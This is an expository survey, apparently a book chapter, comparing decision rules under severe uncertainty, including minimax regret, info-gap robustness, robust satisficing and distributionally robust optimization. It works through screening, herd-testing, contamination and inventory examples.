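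The main objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose q lies between 0 and 0.30. The largest regrets are 0.019 for automation, 0.020 for partial review and 0.040 for full review, so the operator automates. Then another firm offers to review every case, with an average loss of 0.04 for every type of case. At q = 0.30, automation loses 0.067, and the best available loss has dropped from 0.048 to 0.04, so automation's largest regret rises to 0.027. Partial review stays at 0.020, and the new firm has a largest regret of 0.030. The operator therefore rejects the new offer but switches from automation to partial review because of it, even though the losses from those two options haven't changed.

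Charles Manski, an economist who has applied minimax regret to medical treatment, replies that a decision maker faces one actual list of options and need not care about consistency across hypothetical ones. The new offer also makes a real difference, because at q = 0.30 an operator who automates now misses a better result than before. The reply is convincing when the list contains everything the operator could do, but much weaker when a supplier who wants to sell one option can influence which others are listed. An operator who uses minimax regret should settle the list before calculating regrets.

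Low regret also does not ensure an acceptable result. Partial review has the smallest maximum regret for q between 0 and 0.40, but its expected loss is 0.054 when q is 0.40. An operator who has promised to keep expected loss at or below 0.05 throughout that range would still have to choose full review.

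## Info-gap theory, which starts from the required performance

With the methods described so far, the designer chooses a set first and then finds out what loss it allows. Info-gap theory starts from an acceptable result, which an operator already knows if they have promised, for example, to keep expected loss at or below 0.05. The designer then chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the estimate and still achieve that result. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory for decisions in which nobody can say how wrong the best estimate might be.

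Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, contrasts info-gap theory with worst-case analysis, which works well if the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case. Sometimes nobody can, because a new species may change an ecosystem in unknown ways, or scientists may disagree too much about climate models to put a limit on the models' errors. An analyst can still use info-gap theory to work out how wrong a model could be before the result becomes unacceptable.

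### Robustness as the largest tolerable error

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- a system model, which gives the result of each option under given conditions;
- a family of nested sets U(α) around the best estimate, which grow as the number α, called the horizon of uncertainty, increases;
- a performance requirement, such as a limit on expected loss.

The robustness of an option d is the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement everywhere in the set. For a loss limit L:

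*robustness of d = the largest α such that loss(d, u) ≤ L for every u in U(α).*

In the screening example, the system model is the formula for expected loss, and U(α) contains every share q within α of the estimate, 0.05. Suppose the limit on expected loss is 0.035. Automation meets it when 0.01 + 0.19q is at most 0.035. This allows q to reach about 0.132, so automation's robustness is 0.082. Partial review meets the limit only up to a q of 0.083, so its robustness is 0.033. Full review always has an expected loss of 0.05, so it never meets the limit.

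| Loss limit | Full automation | Partial review | Full human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0195 | 0 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.035 | **0.082** | 0.033 | Fails |
| 0.045 | 0.134 | **0.200** | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.283 | **Any increase** |

*Largest increase in q at which each option still meets the limit; bold marks the most robust option where there is a choice to make.*

At a limit of 0.045, the ranking of automation and partial review reverses. Automation starts from a lower loss, but its loss rises about three times as fast. The two are equally robust at a limit of about 0.039, the loss they share at q = 0.154.

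In the first row, the operator demands the best result that the estimate predicts. Automation delivers it only if q is at most 0.05, so any unfavourable error in the estimate breaks the limit. Ben-Haim advises aiming lower because the models behind such predictions may be "grievously wrong".

The theory also defines opportuneness, the smallest horizon at which a much better result than expected becomes possible. Automation could reduce the loss to 0.015 if q were about 0.024 below the estimate, but partial review could never reduce it that far. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options with similar robustness.

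The designer names an acceptable loss instead of the size of an uncertainty set. This is easy when a regulator or a contract has already fixed the limit. Otherwise it can be as hard as choosing the set's size, as Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a self-described harsh critic of the theory, points out. Sniedovich (2010), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 21*, argues that nobody can decide what loss is acceptable without knowing how much robustness they would give up, since a stricter limit lowers robustness.

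The table above gives the operator that information before they settle on a limit. But using it to choose between 0.035 and 0.045 requires judging whether q could plausibly exceed 0.132 or 0.25, which is the same judgement needed to choose a set. Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that deciding how much robustness is enough remains a value judgement.

### The dispute over maximin

Ben-Haim presents info-gap theory as different from worst-case analysis. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, replies that its robustness model is a case of Wald's maximin rule. In one maximin formulation, the operator chooses an option and a horizon together. For a given q in the set, the score is the horizon if the option meets the loss limit, and zero otherwise. Maximizing the lowest score over the set then gives the most robust option.

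Ben-Haim answers that the two rules cannot be identical, because they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the operator believes q could be as high as 0.20 and has a loss limit of 0.035. Maxmin selects partial review, whose worst-case loss is 0.042, compared with 0.048 for automation. Neither option keeps the loss within the limit over that whole range, but automation stays within it over more of the range, so info-gap theory selects automation.

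Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could always describe this choice as maxmin by assuming the operator believes in a suitable, smaller horizon. But operators cannot adjust their own beliefs until the worst case looks acceptable.

The two claims are compatible, because Sniedovich's maximin problem uses a different score from the operator's expected loss. Automation is a sensible choice here if 0.035 is a real cutoff, for example because the operator would lose a licence at any higher loss. Info-gap robustness does not measure how far an option misses the requirement. If the size of the loss matters, partial review looks better, because at q = 0.20 it exceeds the limit by 0.007 and automation exceeds it by 0.013.

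In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2011) use nested sets of probability distributions to compare info-gap theory with minimizing the worst-case expected loss at a fixed horizon. They prove that both rules select the same options if the loss limit equals the lowest worst-case loss achievable at that horizon and this loss starts to rise as soon as the horizon grows. In the screening example, a limit of 0.045 corresponds to a set that reaches q = 0.25. Maxmin over that set selects partial review, with a worst case of exactly 0.045. A designer who plots guaranteed loss against set size can therefore use the graph to find the largest set that meets a given loss limit, or the lowest guaranteed loss for a given set size.

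Maxmin and info-gap theory can disagree where the graph is flat. If q can reach exactly one third, partial review and full review both have a worst-case loss of 0.05, so maxmin ranks them equally. With a limit of 0.05, info-gap theory ranks full review higher because it meets the limit at any q. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would agree with info-gap theory in such a case. They favor maxmin where losses jump, because two options may then break the limit at the same horizon and tie in robustness, even though one has a lower worst-case loss at every horizon.

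### Testing imported animals

Troffaes and Gosling also compared the methods on a practical problem. An inspector has to decide how many animals in an imported herd of 250 to test for an exotic disease. The costs, in arbitrary units, are 10 million if an infected herd passes inspection and 100,000 if the herd is destroyed after a positive test. The cost of testing rises from 1,000 for two animals to 81,000 for ten. The tests are almost perfect, but nobody knows r, the probability that an animal is infected.

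For the info-gap analysis, the researchers used sets containing every r from 0 to h and found the number of tests that keeps expected cost within a given limit for the largest possible h.

| Limit on expected cost | Animals to test | Highest r tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

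They had first solved the problem with a Bayesian analysis, which requires a probability distribution for r. With an average r of 0.16%, that analysis also led to ten tests and an expected cost of about 3 million. The researchers were not surprised by this agreement, since both analyses assumed a similar degree of uncertainty.

The imprecise-probability method rejected options by the same unanimity standard as Nehring. With r limited to 0.148%, every number of tests from one to ten survived. At every horizon in the comparison, the info-gap choice was the highest number that the unanimity standard allowed. Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, info-gap solutions always meet this standard. They recommend info-gap graphs for exploring the surviving options, even to analysts who prefer imprecise probabilities.

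This comparison of recommendations provides no evidence about which number of tests would work best at a real border. The study also held the cost of an outbreak fixed, although British government experts had found such costs severely uncertain. An outbreak of an unknown disease could cost from £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

### Searching outward from a poor estimate

Sniedovich's more serious objection concerns the estimate at the centre of the sets. In *Fooled by Local Robustness*, Sniedovich (2012) warns against using a "radius of stability" to measure robustness against severe uncertainty. This is the size of the largest ball around a nominal value inside which a system stays stable, and engineers have used it for decades to study small disturbances. The search stops at the first failure, so it gives no information about conditions farther away. If the estimate is little more than a guess,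 there is no reason to expect the truth to be near it. In an earlier article, Sniedovich calls the theory "thoroughly unsuitable" for severe uncertainty on these grounds.

Suppose another supplier offers a screening system that meets the limit of 0.045 at every q except between 0.08 and 0.10, where a fault affects it. Its robustness is 0.03, compared with 0.134 for automation, so info-gap theory ranks automation higher, even though automation meets the limit only up to q = 0.184 and the other system meets it over 98% of the possible range.

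Ben-Haim replies that the analysis is not local, because the sets usually expand without limit. The best guess influences the decision, but the method is used to test how wrong that guess can be before performance falls below the requirement, not to assume the guess is correct. Ben-Haim later added that confidence is justified only near the best guess when robustness is low, and over a wide range when it is high.

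The first part of this reply does not deal with the faulty system, because sets beyond the first failure never affect the result. But many problems have no isolated failures. In the original screening example, loss rises steadily with q, so each option has a single cutoff. If the estimate were 0.10 instead of 0.05, the robustness of automation and of partial review under a limit of 0.045 would each fall by 0.05, and their ranking would stay the same. In the herd study, the sets start from an infection rate of zero, but expected cost also rises with r over the range studied, so a different starting point would not change the ranking.

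Whether a robustness of 0.20 is enough still depends on the quality of the estimate. It is reassuring if the estimate of 0.05 comes from a similar site, and much less so if the estimate is a guess. In *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013) reviewed the method's use in ecology and named four concerns: sensitivity to initial estimates, the local nature of the analysis, arbitrary models of error, and the ad hoc use of plausibility. They argue, in a passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (Sniedovich, 2008), that appeals to plausibility contradict the theory's core premise.

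This criticism is fair when applied to a theory that is supposed to work without any assumption about how large the error might be. It matters less for a designer who uses info-gap theory only to find the cutoffs and then looks for separate evidence about q.

Sniedovich also discusses a defence of info-gap theory by the ecologist Mark Burgman, who argues that when a conservation agency has to buy a reserve or build a fence, it needs to know how far its estimate could be off before the plan stops working. Sniedovich answers that published conservation studies use the theory more ambitiously, to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty. Burgman's narrower use is much easier to defend.

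Hayes and colleagues also found that almost all of the ecological studies examined uncertain parameters. The studies typically did not account for errors in the model's structure or dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. They advise ecologists not to treat info-gap theory as a default method.

### Putting several uncertainties on one scale

With more than one uncertain quantity, the designer has to decide how fast the sets grow in each direction, and this choice can determine which option ranks as more robust. Suppose the loss limit is 0.045 and reviewers' time, whose price may rise, accounts for 0.02 of the expected loss from partial review. If each step of the horizon adds one percentage point to q and 1% to the price, partial review can withstand 15 steps. Automation uses no reviewers and can withstand 13.4, so partial review is more robust. If each step adds 2% to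 the price instead, partial review can withstand only 12 steps, and automation is more robust.

The costs and the cases are the same in both versions. The designer of a Wasserstein set faces a similar problem when putting years of age and blood values on a common scale. Past variation in prices and in q would help set the scale here, but a designer with such data knows more than the theory assumes.

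*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) examines a choice of this kind, based on a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A spill had left contaminant in the soil above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. Removing the contaminant is expensive and can expose workers to it, so the laboratory needed to know how much to remove.

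The system model calculates the concentration of contaminant at a point 20 metres from the source. The requirement is that it never exceed 25 kilograms per cubic metre, and a concentration of at most 5 would be a desirable bonus. The main uncertainty is the rate at which contaminant flows into the aquifer over the years. If I(t) is the actual flow at time t and Ĩ(t) is the estimated flow, the set with horizon α contains every flow for which

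*∫ (I(t) − Ĩ(t))² dt ≤ α² ∫ Ĩ(t)² dt.*

This allows one very large surge, many smaller ones, or any mixture with the same total. Removing about 4% of the contaminant gives a robustness of zero, because the estimated concentration is then at the limit. Removing 6% gives a robustness of 0.01, meaning the plan tolerates a 1% error in the flow. Removing 50% raises the tolerable error to 39%. At about 76%, the estimated concentration also meets the stricter goal of 5.

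Harp and Vesselinov measure the error relative to the flow they expect after the clean-up. Removing half of the contaminant halves the expected flow, so a 39% error is then about 20% of the flow expected with no clean-up. If the actual error does not shrink as workers remove contaminant, the reported figures overstate the protection from extra removal.

Robustness keeps rising as the laboratory removes more, and it becomes infinite when nothing is left. Maximizing robustness alone would therefore lead to complete removal, whatever the cost. Harp and Vesselinov suggest removing between 10% and 75% if the decision makers accept a higher risk, and more than 75% if they do not. They also suggest plotting robustness against cost. Someone still has to judge whether the flow could plausibly be off by more than 39%, so the problem of choosing the size of the set remains. Harp and Vesselinov also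 treat the speed of the groundwater as known, although they note that information about it can be extremely limited.

### Robustness and the chance of success

An info-gap model does not specify which values are likely, but Ben-Haim argues that the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement. Several "proxy theorems" give conditions under which any change that increases robustness also raises this probability, or at least does not lower it.

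The screening example shows how this is possible. With a limit of 0.045, automation succeeds for every q up to 0.184 and partial review for every q up to 0.25. Partial review succeeds whenever automation does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different q values. Its probability of success may still be low, as Ben-Haim acknowledges.

The argument fails when the price of reviewers' time is also uncertain. Only automation meets the limit if the price doubles and q stays at 0.05, but only partial review meets it if q rises to 0.20 and the price stays the same. The operator then needs some idea of which change is more likely, so robustness is a poor substitute for probability when the ranking depends on the choice of scale.

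*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) leaves info-gap theory aside but raises a similar problem for Robust Decision Making, a method developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organization RAND. Analysts who use this method simulate many possible futures and look for policies that do reasonably well in most of them. One study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies under 1,611 combinations of assumptions.

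Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that this kind of robustness may implicitly rely on probabilities. To claim that one policy does well in more futures than another, analysts need a way to measure how many futures each does well in, and such a measure behaves like a probability. For example, if q can be anything from 0 to 1, partial review meets the limit of 0.045 over 25% of the range and automation meets it over about 18%. These percentages are also the policies' chances of success if every q is equally likely.

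Analysts can instead count the probability distributions under which a policy has an acceptable expected result. But if counting amounts to assigning each distribution a probability, averaging over them produces a single distribution, which the analysts said their evidence could not support.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer. A measure over a set of distributions is a probability only if exactly one distribution in the set is correct. Some philosophers hold that incomplete evidence calls for an incomplete opinion, which the whole set represents. On this view, no single distribution is correct, and the measure only shows how much of the set supports each option.

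They are not sure how persuasive this is. Researchers in the field often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct distribution to find. The answer is also unavailable to analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen. The screening operator is in the same position, since the new site has one actual value of q.

Info-gap theory avoids the literal form of this challenge because it compares distances from an estimate rather than counting anything. But its users still need a reason to prefer the option that tolerates a larger error. If that option succeeds whenever the other does, that is reason enough. Otherwise, the most natural reason is that small errors are more likely than large ones, which is a judgement about probability.

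### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad's other challenge is that a designer could want robustness without satisficing, which means aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best one. The designer could still optimize by choosing the option that is best under the largest number of distributions. Martin Starr proposed a rule of this kind, the domain criterion, in 1966.

The best-known defence of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who described people searching through options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. This saves effort, but Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it does not justify satisficing when all the options are already available.

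Their own answer treats each distribution in the set as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each votes only for its favourite option, as in a plurality election. Under robust satisficing, each votes for every option it finds acceptable, as in approval voting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combined tax and subsidy to a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the combined policy, their supporters may split evenly, and the tax wins a plurality vote with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the split would do no harm. This matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any option into many slightly different versions.

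Approval voting has this advantage only if the standard for approval does not depend on which options are available. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold. They reject the usual Robust Decision Making practice of calling a policy acceptable if its regret is small, because a new option can change the regret of all the others, as the new firm's offer did in the screening example. Lempert and colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers do not want their choices to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it and the regret were therefore zero.

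Info-gap theory uses a fixed requirement, so adding a new option cannot change the robustness of existing ones. The voting argument favors info-gap theory over Starr's rule, but not over every rule that optimizes. Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that other voting methods that need no approval threshold may be better than both plurality and approval voting.

A threshold also discards information. With a limit of 0.045, expected losses of 0.020 and 0.044 count as equally good, and losses of 0.046 and 0.20 as equally bad. This is harmless if the limit marks a real change in consequences, such as the loss of a licence. But an operator who picked 0.045 because it seemed reasonable would have good reason to care how large the loss is on both sides of the limit.

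## Robust satisficing and distributionally robust optimization compared

In *Robust Satisficing*, Long, Sim and Zhou (2023) keep the idea of an acceptable target but also consider how fast the expected loss can rise above it.

### Targets and fragility

The designer chooses a target τ for the expected loss. With a nominal distribution P̂ and a distance d between distributions, the problem is then:

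*Choose x and k ≥ 0 to minimize k, so that E_P[ℓ(x, Z)] ≤ τ + k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P.*

Long and colleagues call the lowest possible k the fragility. It is the most that the expected loss can exceed the target for each unit of distance from the nominal distribution. The chosen decision must therefore meet the target under the nominal distribution, where the distance is zero.

In the screening example, let the distance be |q − 0.05| and the target loss 0.035. Full review always loses 0.05, which is above the target, so it is ruled out. For the other two options, the excess loss per unit of distance is greatest when every case is unusual, at a distance of 0.95. Automation then loses 0.20, which is 0.165 above the target, so its fragility is 0.165/0.95, or 0.174. Partial review loses 0.09, so its fragility is 0.058. The operator therefore chooses partial review, which guarantees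 an expected loss of at most 0.035 + 0.058 × |q − 0.05|. This limit is 0.044 at q = 0.20 and 0.055 at q = 0.40.

DRO with a radius of 0.15 also selects partial review, and guarantees a loss of at most 0.042 for every q up to 0.20. Robust satisficing has no such cutoff, as Yan, Zhou and Guo (2024) point out in *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model*, but the loss it allows grows with distance from the reference distribution. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) draws this limit as a "fragility cone" that widens as the disturbance grows.

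"Every distribution" also covers only the changes that the model's distance can measure. If unusual cases become harder while q stays at 0.05, the distance is still zero, and the loss can exceed the limit.

Yan and colleagues measure distance by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which connects the model to multiplier preferences. Their version looks for the smallest λ at which

*λ ln E[e^(ℓ/λ)] ≤ τ,*

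where E is the average under the nominal distribution. The left side is the penalized worst case of multiplier preferences, with λ in place of θ. There, the designer had to pick θ directly. Here, the designer picks a target loss and solves for the number. With a target of 0.035, λ is 0.10 for automation and about 0.06 for partial review, so partial review is again the choice. Like a Kullback-Leibler set, this version does not cover cases that are absent from the data.

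### The difference from info-gap theory

Robust satisficing is easy to confuse with info-gap theory's robustness model, which Ben-Haim also calls "robust satisficing" in the 2006 edition of his book, as Sniedovich notes in *The satisficing vs optimizing debate*. Both methods start from an acceptable result, but they can rank the same options in opposite orders.

With a limit of 0.035, info-gap theory selects automation, because q can rise further before its loss exceeds the limit. Robust satisficing selects partial review, because its loss rises much more slowly above the limit. Automation suits an operator with a hard cutoff, while partial review suits one who cares how far the loss exceeds the limit.

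Robust satisficing also examines more of the range than info-gap analysis, which stops at the first failure. This was the basis of Sniedovich's complaint about local robustness. The rival screening system described earlier met a limit of 0.045 except when q was between 0.08 and 0.10. If its loss in that range is 0.047, it exceeds the limit by 0.002 at a distance of at least 0.03, so its fragility is at most 0.067. Automation has a fragility of 0.163 at the same target. Robust satisficing would therefore favour the rival, which info-gap theory ranked lower.

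Robust satisficing considers every distribution, so its results can depend on implausible ones. The fragility of automation comes from q = 1, where every case is unusual, and the operator may consider that absurd. An operator who can rule it out should restrict the distributions the model considers.

### Matching a target to a radius

Wang, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *On the Equivalence and Performance of Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Satisficing*, show that DRO and robust satisficing have the same family of solutions if both use a Wasserstein distance and the loss is convex in the decision. Convexity here means that a blend of two decisions never loses more than the same blend of their losses. For every robust satisficing target, there is a radius at which DRO gives the same decision, and vice versa. Any bound proved for one method therefore also applies to the other.

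The proof rewrites DRO as a choice of target. If k(τ) is the lowest fragility available at target τ, DRO with radius r minimizes

*τ + r × k(τ).*

A higher target τ is worth accepting only if it lowers the fragility k(τ) enough. At the best target, raising τ by a small amount Δ lowers the fragility by Δ/r, so the matching radius r is −1 divided by the slope of k(τ).

The screening example has the same structure. At a target of 0.0195, only automation is possible, with a fragility of 0.19. At 0.033, partial review becomes possible, with a fragility of 0.06. Raising the target by 0.0135 therefore lowers the fragility by 0.13, a ratio of 0.104. This ratio is the radius at which DRO switches from automation to partial review, since 0.05 + 0.104 is 0.154. Any target from 0.033 up to 0.05 leads to partial review, as does any radius between 0.104 and 0.283.

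The match can fail when decisions are all-or-nothing. An appendix example by Wang and colleagues reduces to three plans with nominal costs of −2, −1 and 0, which rise by up to 7, 5.5 and 3 per unit of distance. At a radius of 0.5, their worst-case costs are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.5. The middle plan is never the best under DRO, because the first is better at smaller radii and the third at larger ones. But with a target between −1 and 0, robust satisficing selects the middle plan, because the third plan's nominal cost exceeds the target and the first plan is more fragile.

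### Four terms in the bounds

The equivalence does not settle which method to use, because a designer has to fix the radius or the target before knowing how the deployment distribution differs from the source. Li and colleagues therefore compare the methods by how far the expected loss in deployment can exceed the best achievable there. Their upper bound for ordinary training had three parts: sensitivity to shift, the gap between environments, and statistical error. The bounds for the two robust methods have lower sensitivity but add a fourth part, the extra loss that comes from being robust.

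| Method | Remaining sensitivity to shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | L × distance from source to deployment | None |
| DRO | L × distance from the nearest member of the set to deployment | How far the loss of the best source decision rises in the worst case over the set |
| Robust satisficing | k × distance from source to deployment | ε, the tolerance |

*L is the most that the loss of any decision can change per unit of change in the data. The tolerance ε is the target minus the lowest average loss on the training data.*

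DRO reduces the distance used in the sensitivity term, while robust satisficing reduces the rate that multiplies the distance. Suppose L is 1 and the deployment distribution is 3 units away. DRO with a radius of 1 reduces the sensitivity term from 3 to 2, and robust satisficing with a fragility of 0.4 reduces it to 1.2. If the distance is 1 or less, DRO removes the term, but robust satisficing leaves 40% of it. Both methods then add a term for the performance lost by being robust. A larger radius or a higher tolerance increases that loss while reducing the sensitivity.

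The gap between environments is the same for every method. It is negative when the deployment environment is harder, because some of the extra loss there is unavoidable and is not attributed to the decision.

The statistical error shrinks at the same rate for all three methods, though with larger constants for the robust ones. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gave an earlier error bound that shrank only at the slow Wasserstein rate when the data had many dimensions. That bound also grew steadily with the target, so it could not show any benefit from a higher target.

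### An example with one data point

Li and colleagues illustrate the bounds with a loss of |1 − xz|, where x is a decision between 0 and 1 and z is the data. At the source, z is always 1, so there is no sampling error. Ordinary training chooses x = 1, which has no loss there.

DRO chooses the same x for any radius below 1. Lowering x by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss at the source and reduces the loss from a shift by 0.1 per unit of distance, so it lowers the worst-case loss only if the radius is more than 1. Robust satisficing reduces fragility as far as its tolerance ε allows, so it chooses x = 1 − ε. With a tolerance of 0.6, x and the fragility are both 0.4.

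| z in deployment | Loss: ordinary training and DRO | Loss: robust satisficing | Bound: DRO, radius 0.5 | Bound: robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

*Losses and their upper limits at a tolerance of 0.6. For ordinary training, the limit equals the loss.*

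If nothing shifts, robust satisficing loses 0.6 for no benefit. If z becomes 2, it loses 0.2 and the other two methods lose 1. It loses less than they do only when z rises above about 1.43 or falls below 0.

At z = 2, though, all the bounds are 1, so a designer who compared only the bounds would see no difference between methods whose losses are 0.2 and 1. DRO's bound in this example is the larger of the shift size and the radius, so it is never lower than the bound for ordinary training. Upper bounds can show how a method is supposed to help, but a method with a lower upper bound does not necessarily have a lower loss.

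The example also shows that the match between target and radius can mean little. Every tolerance between 0 and 1 matches the same radius, 1. At that radius every x has the same worst case, so DRO gives no reason to prefer x = 0.4. At any larger radius, the DRO solution is x = 0, which has a loss of 1 whatever happens.

### Known size, unknown direction

Li and colleagues next suppose that the designer knows something about the shift, in one case its exact distance r but not its direction. DRO can use r directly as its radius. For robust satisficing, they take the decision from ordinary training, find its worst-case loss over the set of radius r, and use that as the target.

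When DRO's ambiguity set includes the deployment distribution and there is enough data, the two methods give up about the same amount of performance for robustness. DRO's sensitivity term is then zero, but robust satisficing still has a term of k × r, so the bound favours DRO.

They tested this on a shop that stocks two products. Demand for each is normal, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The shop can stock 105 units in total. They shifted the mean demands by a fixed distance in 500 random directions. They limited DRO's set to normal distributions with shifted means, because an unrestricted Wasserstein set would lead to the same stock order as ordinary training.

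DRO had lower overall losses than robust satisficing at every distance tested. Robust satisficing did worse overall than ordinary training, and the difference grew with the distance. DRO did better because it ordered more of product 2, which is expensive to run out of. This increased losses when demand rose mainly for product 1, but the savings when demand shifted in other directions were larger.

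### Known direction, unknown size

In the other case, the designer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size, which gives one expected deployment distribution. DRO uses the distance to that distribution as its radius, and robust satisficing uses the ordinary decision's loss under that distribution as its target.

The cost of robustness is now usually lower for robust satisficing. DRO guards against the worst distribution within the radius, in any direction, and the expected distribution is rarely that bad. Robust satisficing also has the lower sensitivity term if

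*guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L.*

With a fragility of 0.4 and L = 1, the guess has to be at most 60% of the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, DRO has no remaining sensitivity but a higher cost, so the bounds do not show which method is better. If the known direction is the worst one, the costs are equal, and DRO has the better bound unless the guess is far too low.

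A designer cannot check this condition in advance. Anyone who knew that the guess was only 60% of the true distance would raise the guess. The result is more useful as a warning that a method whose protection continues past the guess is safer when people tend to underestimate shifts badly.

The researchers tested the same shop with a true shift of 16 units and guesses ranging from one third of that size to four times it. They drew 50 directions in which demand rose mainly for product 2 and 50 in which it rose mainly for product 1. In the first group, both robust methods could beat ordinary training when the guess was far too low, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. DRO did better than robust satisficing once the guess was too high, although very high guesses hurt it too. In the second group, robust satisficing got worse quickly as the guess grew. DRO stayed close to ordinary training at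 low guesses and became worse at high ones.

The second group did badly because both methods protected product 2 even though the designer knew that demand for product 1 would rise. Both use the direction of the shift only to set the radius or the target, and then guard against shifts in every direction. The shop also had less than 2 units of spare capacity after ordinary training's order of about 51 units of product 1 and 52 of product 2, so extra stock of one product soon displaced the other. A designer who knows the direction would do better to move the nominal distribution that way, as Sutter and colleagues do with expert knowledge.

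### Stocking ten stores

Li and colleagues also tried a larger problem, network lot-sizing, in which ten stores order stock before they know demand. Afterwards the stores can ship units to each other, at a price proportional to distance, or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Each store can hold 40 units, and its demand has a mean of 20 and a variance of 50. The researchers set the price of advance orders at 5, 10 or 20 and shifted average demand by 4 in a random upward direction. The designer knew the direction of the shift but had to guess its size.

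When the guess was too low, both robust methods generally had lower average costs than ordinary training, which ordered too little. Robust satisficing beat DRO when the guess was much too low. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of advance orders:

- At 5, DRO filled the stores quickly and did much worse than both other methods. Its emergency costs were already close to zero, so the extra stock saved almost nothing.
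- At 20, DRO ordered more cautiously and could beat robust satisficing, which kept adding stock roughly in proportion to the guess and eventually cost more than ordinary training.

Robust satisficing generally had lower costs than DRO on bad days, as measured by the cost that only 5% of days exceeded. This held across all three prices and most guesses. A repeat with a true distance of 3 gave broadly similar results.

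The shift was small, however. A distance of 4 spread over ten stores adds at most about 12.6 units, or 6%, to a total average demand of 200. The study does not show how either method would perform if demand rose by half.

The results of the comparison also reflect the rules for setting the two methods' parameters more than the methods themselves. Wang and colleagues had proved that both methods have the same family of solutions in this kind of lot-sizing problem, so DRO with a different radius would have produced the robust satisficing decision. Li and colleagues plotted the targets from their rule against those that would reproduce DRO's decisions. At a price of 5, their rule set much lower targets over most of the range, which made robust satisficing less cautious than DRO. At a price of 20, it mostly set higher targets. Wang and colleagues also conclude that performance can depend on how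 the designer selects the parameters, even though the methods are equivalent in theory.

### Losses that the theory excludes

All three bounds assume that the data and the loss are bounded and that a small change in the data changes the loss only slightly. The last assumption rules out losses that jump, such as counting each wrong classification as 1 and each right one as 0, because no finite L can limit the rate of change at a jump. Designers often train classifiers on a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, but the bounds then apply to the substitute, not to the number of mistakes.

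The comparisons of the cost of robustness also need the average source loss to rise at least quadratically on both sides of the best decision. That condition can fail for logistic loss when some inputs duplicate others, because many different models then fit the source equally well. (The simulations used normal distributions, which are unbounded. Li and colleagues take the results as a sign that the methods work more widely than the proofs do.)

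### Choosing the target

Supporters of robust satisficing argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it is in the same units as the loss. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) gives the example of people with type 1 diabetes, who calculate their insulin dose from an estimate of the carbohydrates in a meal. The estimates are often wrong, and it is hard to say which distributions of errors are plausible. But doctors already work with a range of safe blood glucose levels, which can serve as a target.

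In that example the target comes from medicine. Where no such standard exists, Long and colleagues suggest setting the target a certain percentage above the lowest loss on the training data. For the screening system, a tolerance of 10% gives a target of 0.0215, which only automation meets. Partial review needs at least 69%, and full review needs 156%. Nothing about the new site makes 10% more suitable than 69%. To choose between them, the operator would have to judge how far q could rise.

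In some problems, a poorly chosen target in robust satisficing may do less damage than a poorly chosen radius in DRO. Li, Xu and Zhan found in their experiments that robust satisficing was less sensitive to its target than DRO was to its radius. The lot-sizing results show the same pattern when advance orders are cheap, but not when they are expensive. Developers can use cross-validation to choose either the target or the radius, but only for conditions like those the data came from.

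When the two methods share their solutions, a designer can check a proposed target by calculating the matching radius. For example, an operator might choose a target of 0.035 because that loss seems acceptable. This target leads to the same choice as preparing for a limit on q somewhere between 0.154 and 0.333, so it is too low if the new site could plausibly have 40% unusual cases.

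## Setting the size by what is at stake

Whether a 40% share of unusual cases is plausible enough to prepare for may depend on the harm it would cause. An online shop that sorts customers' emails can reasonably ignore a possibility that a hospital should not, even if both have the same evidence. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), the decision theorist Brian Hill proposes a decision rule based on this idea, in which the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence a probability judgement needs before it may guide the choice.

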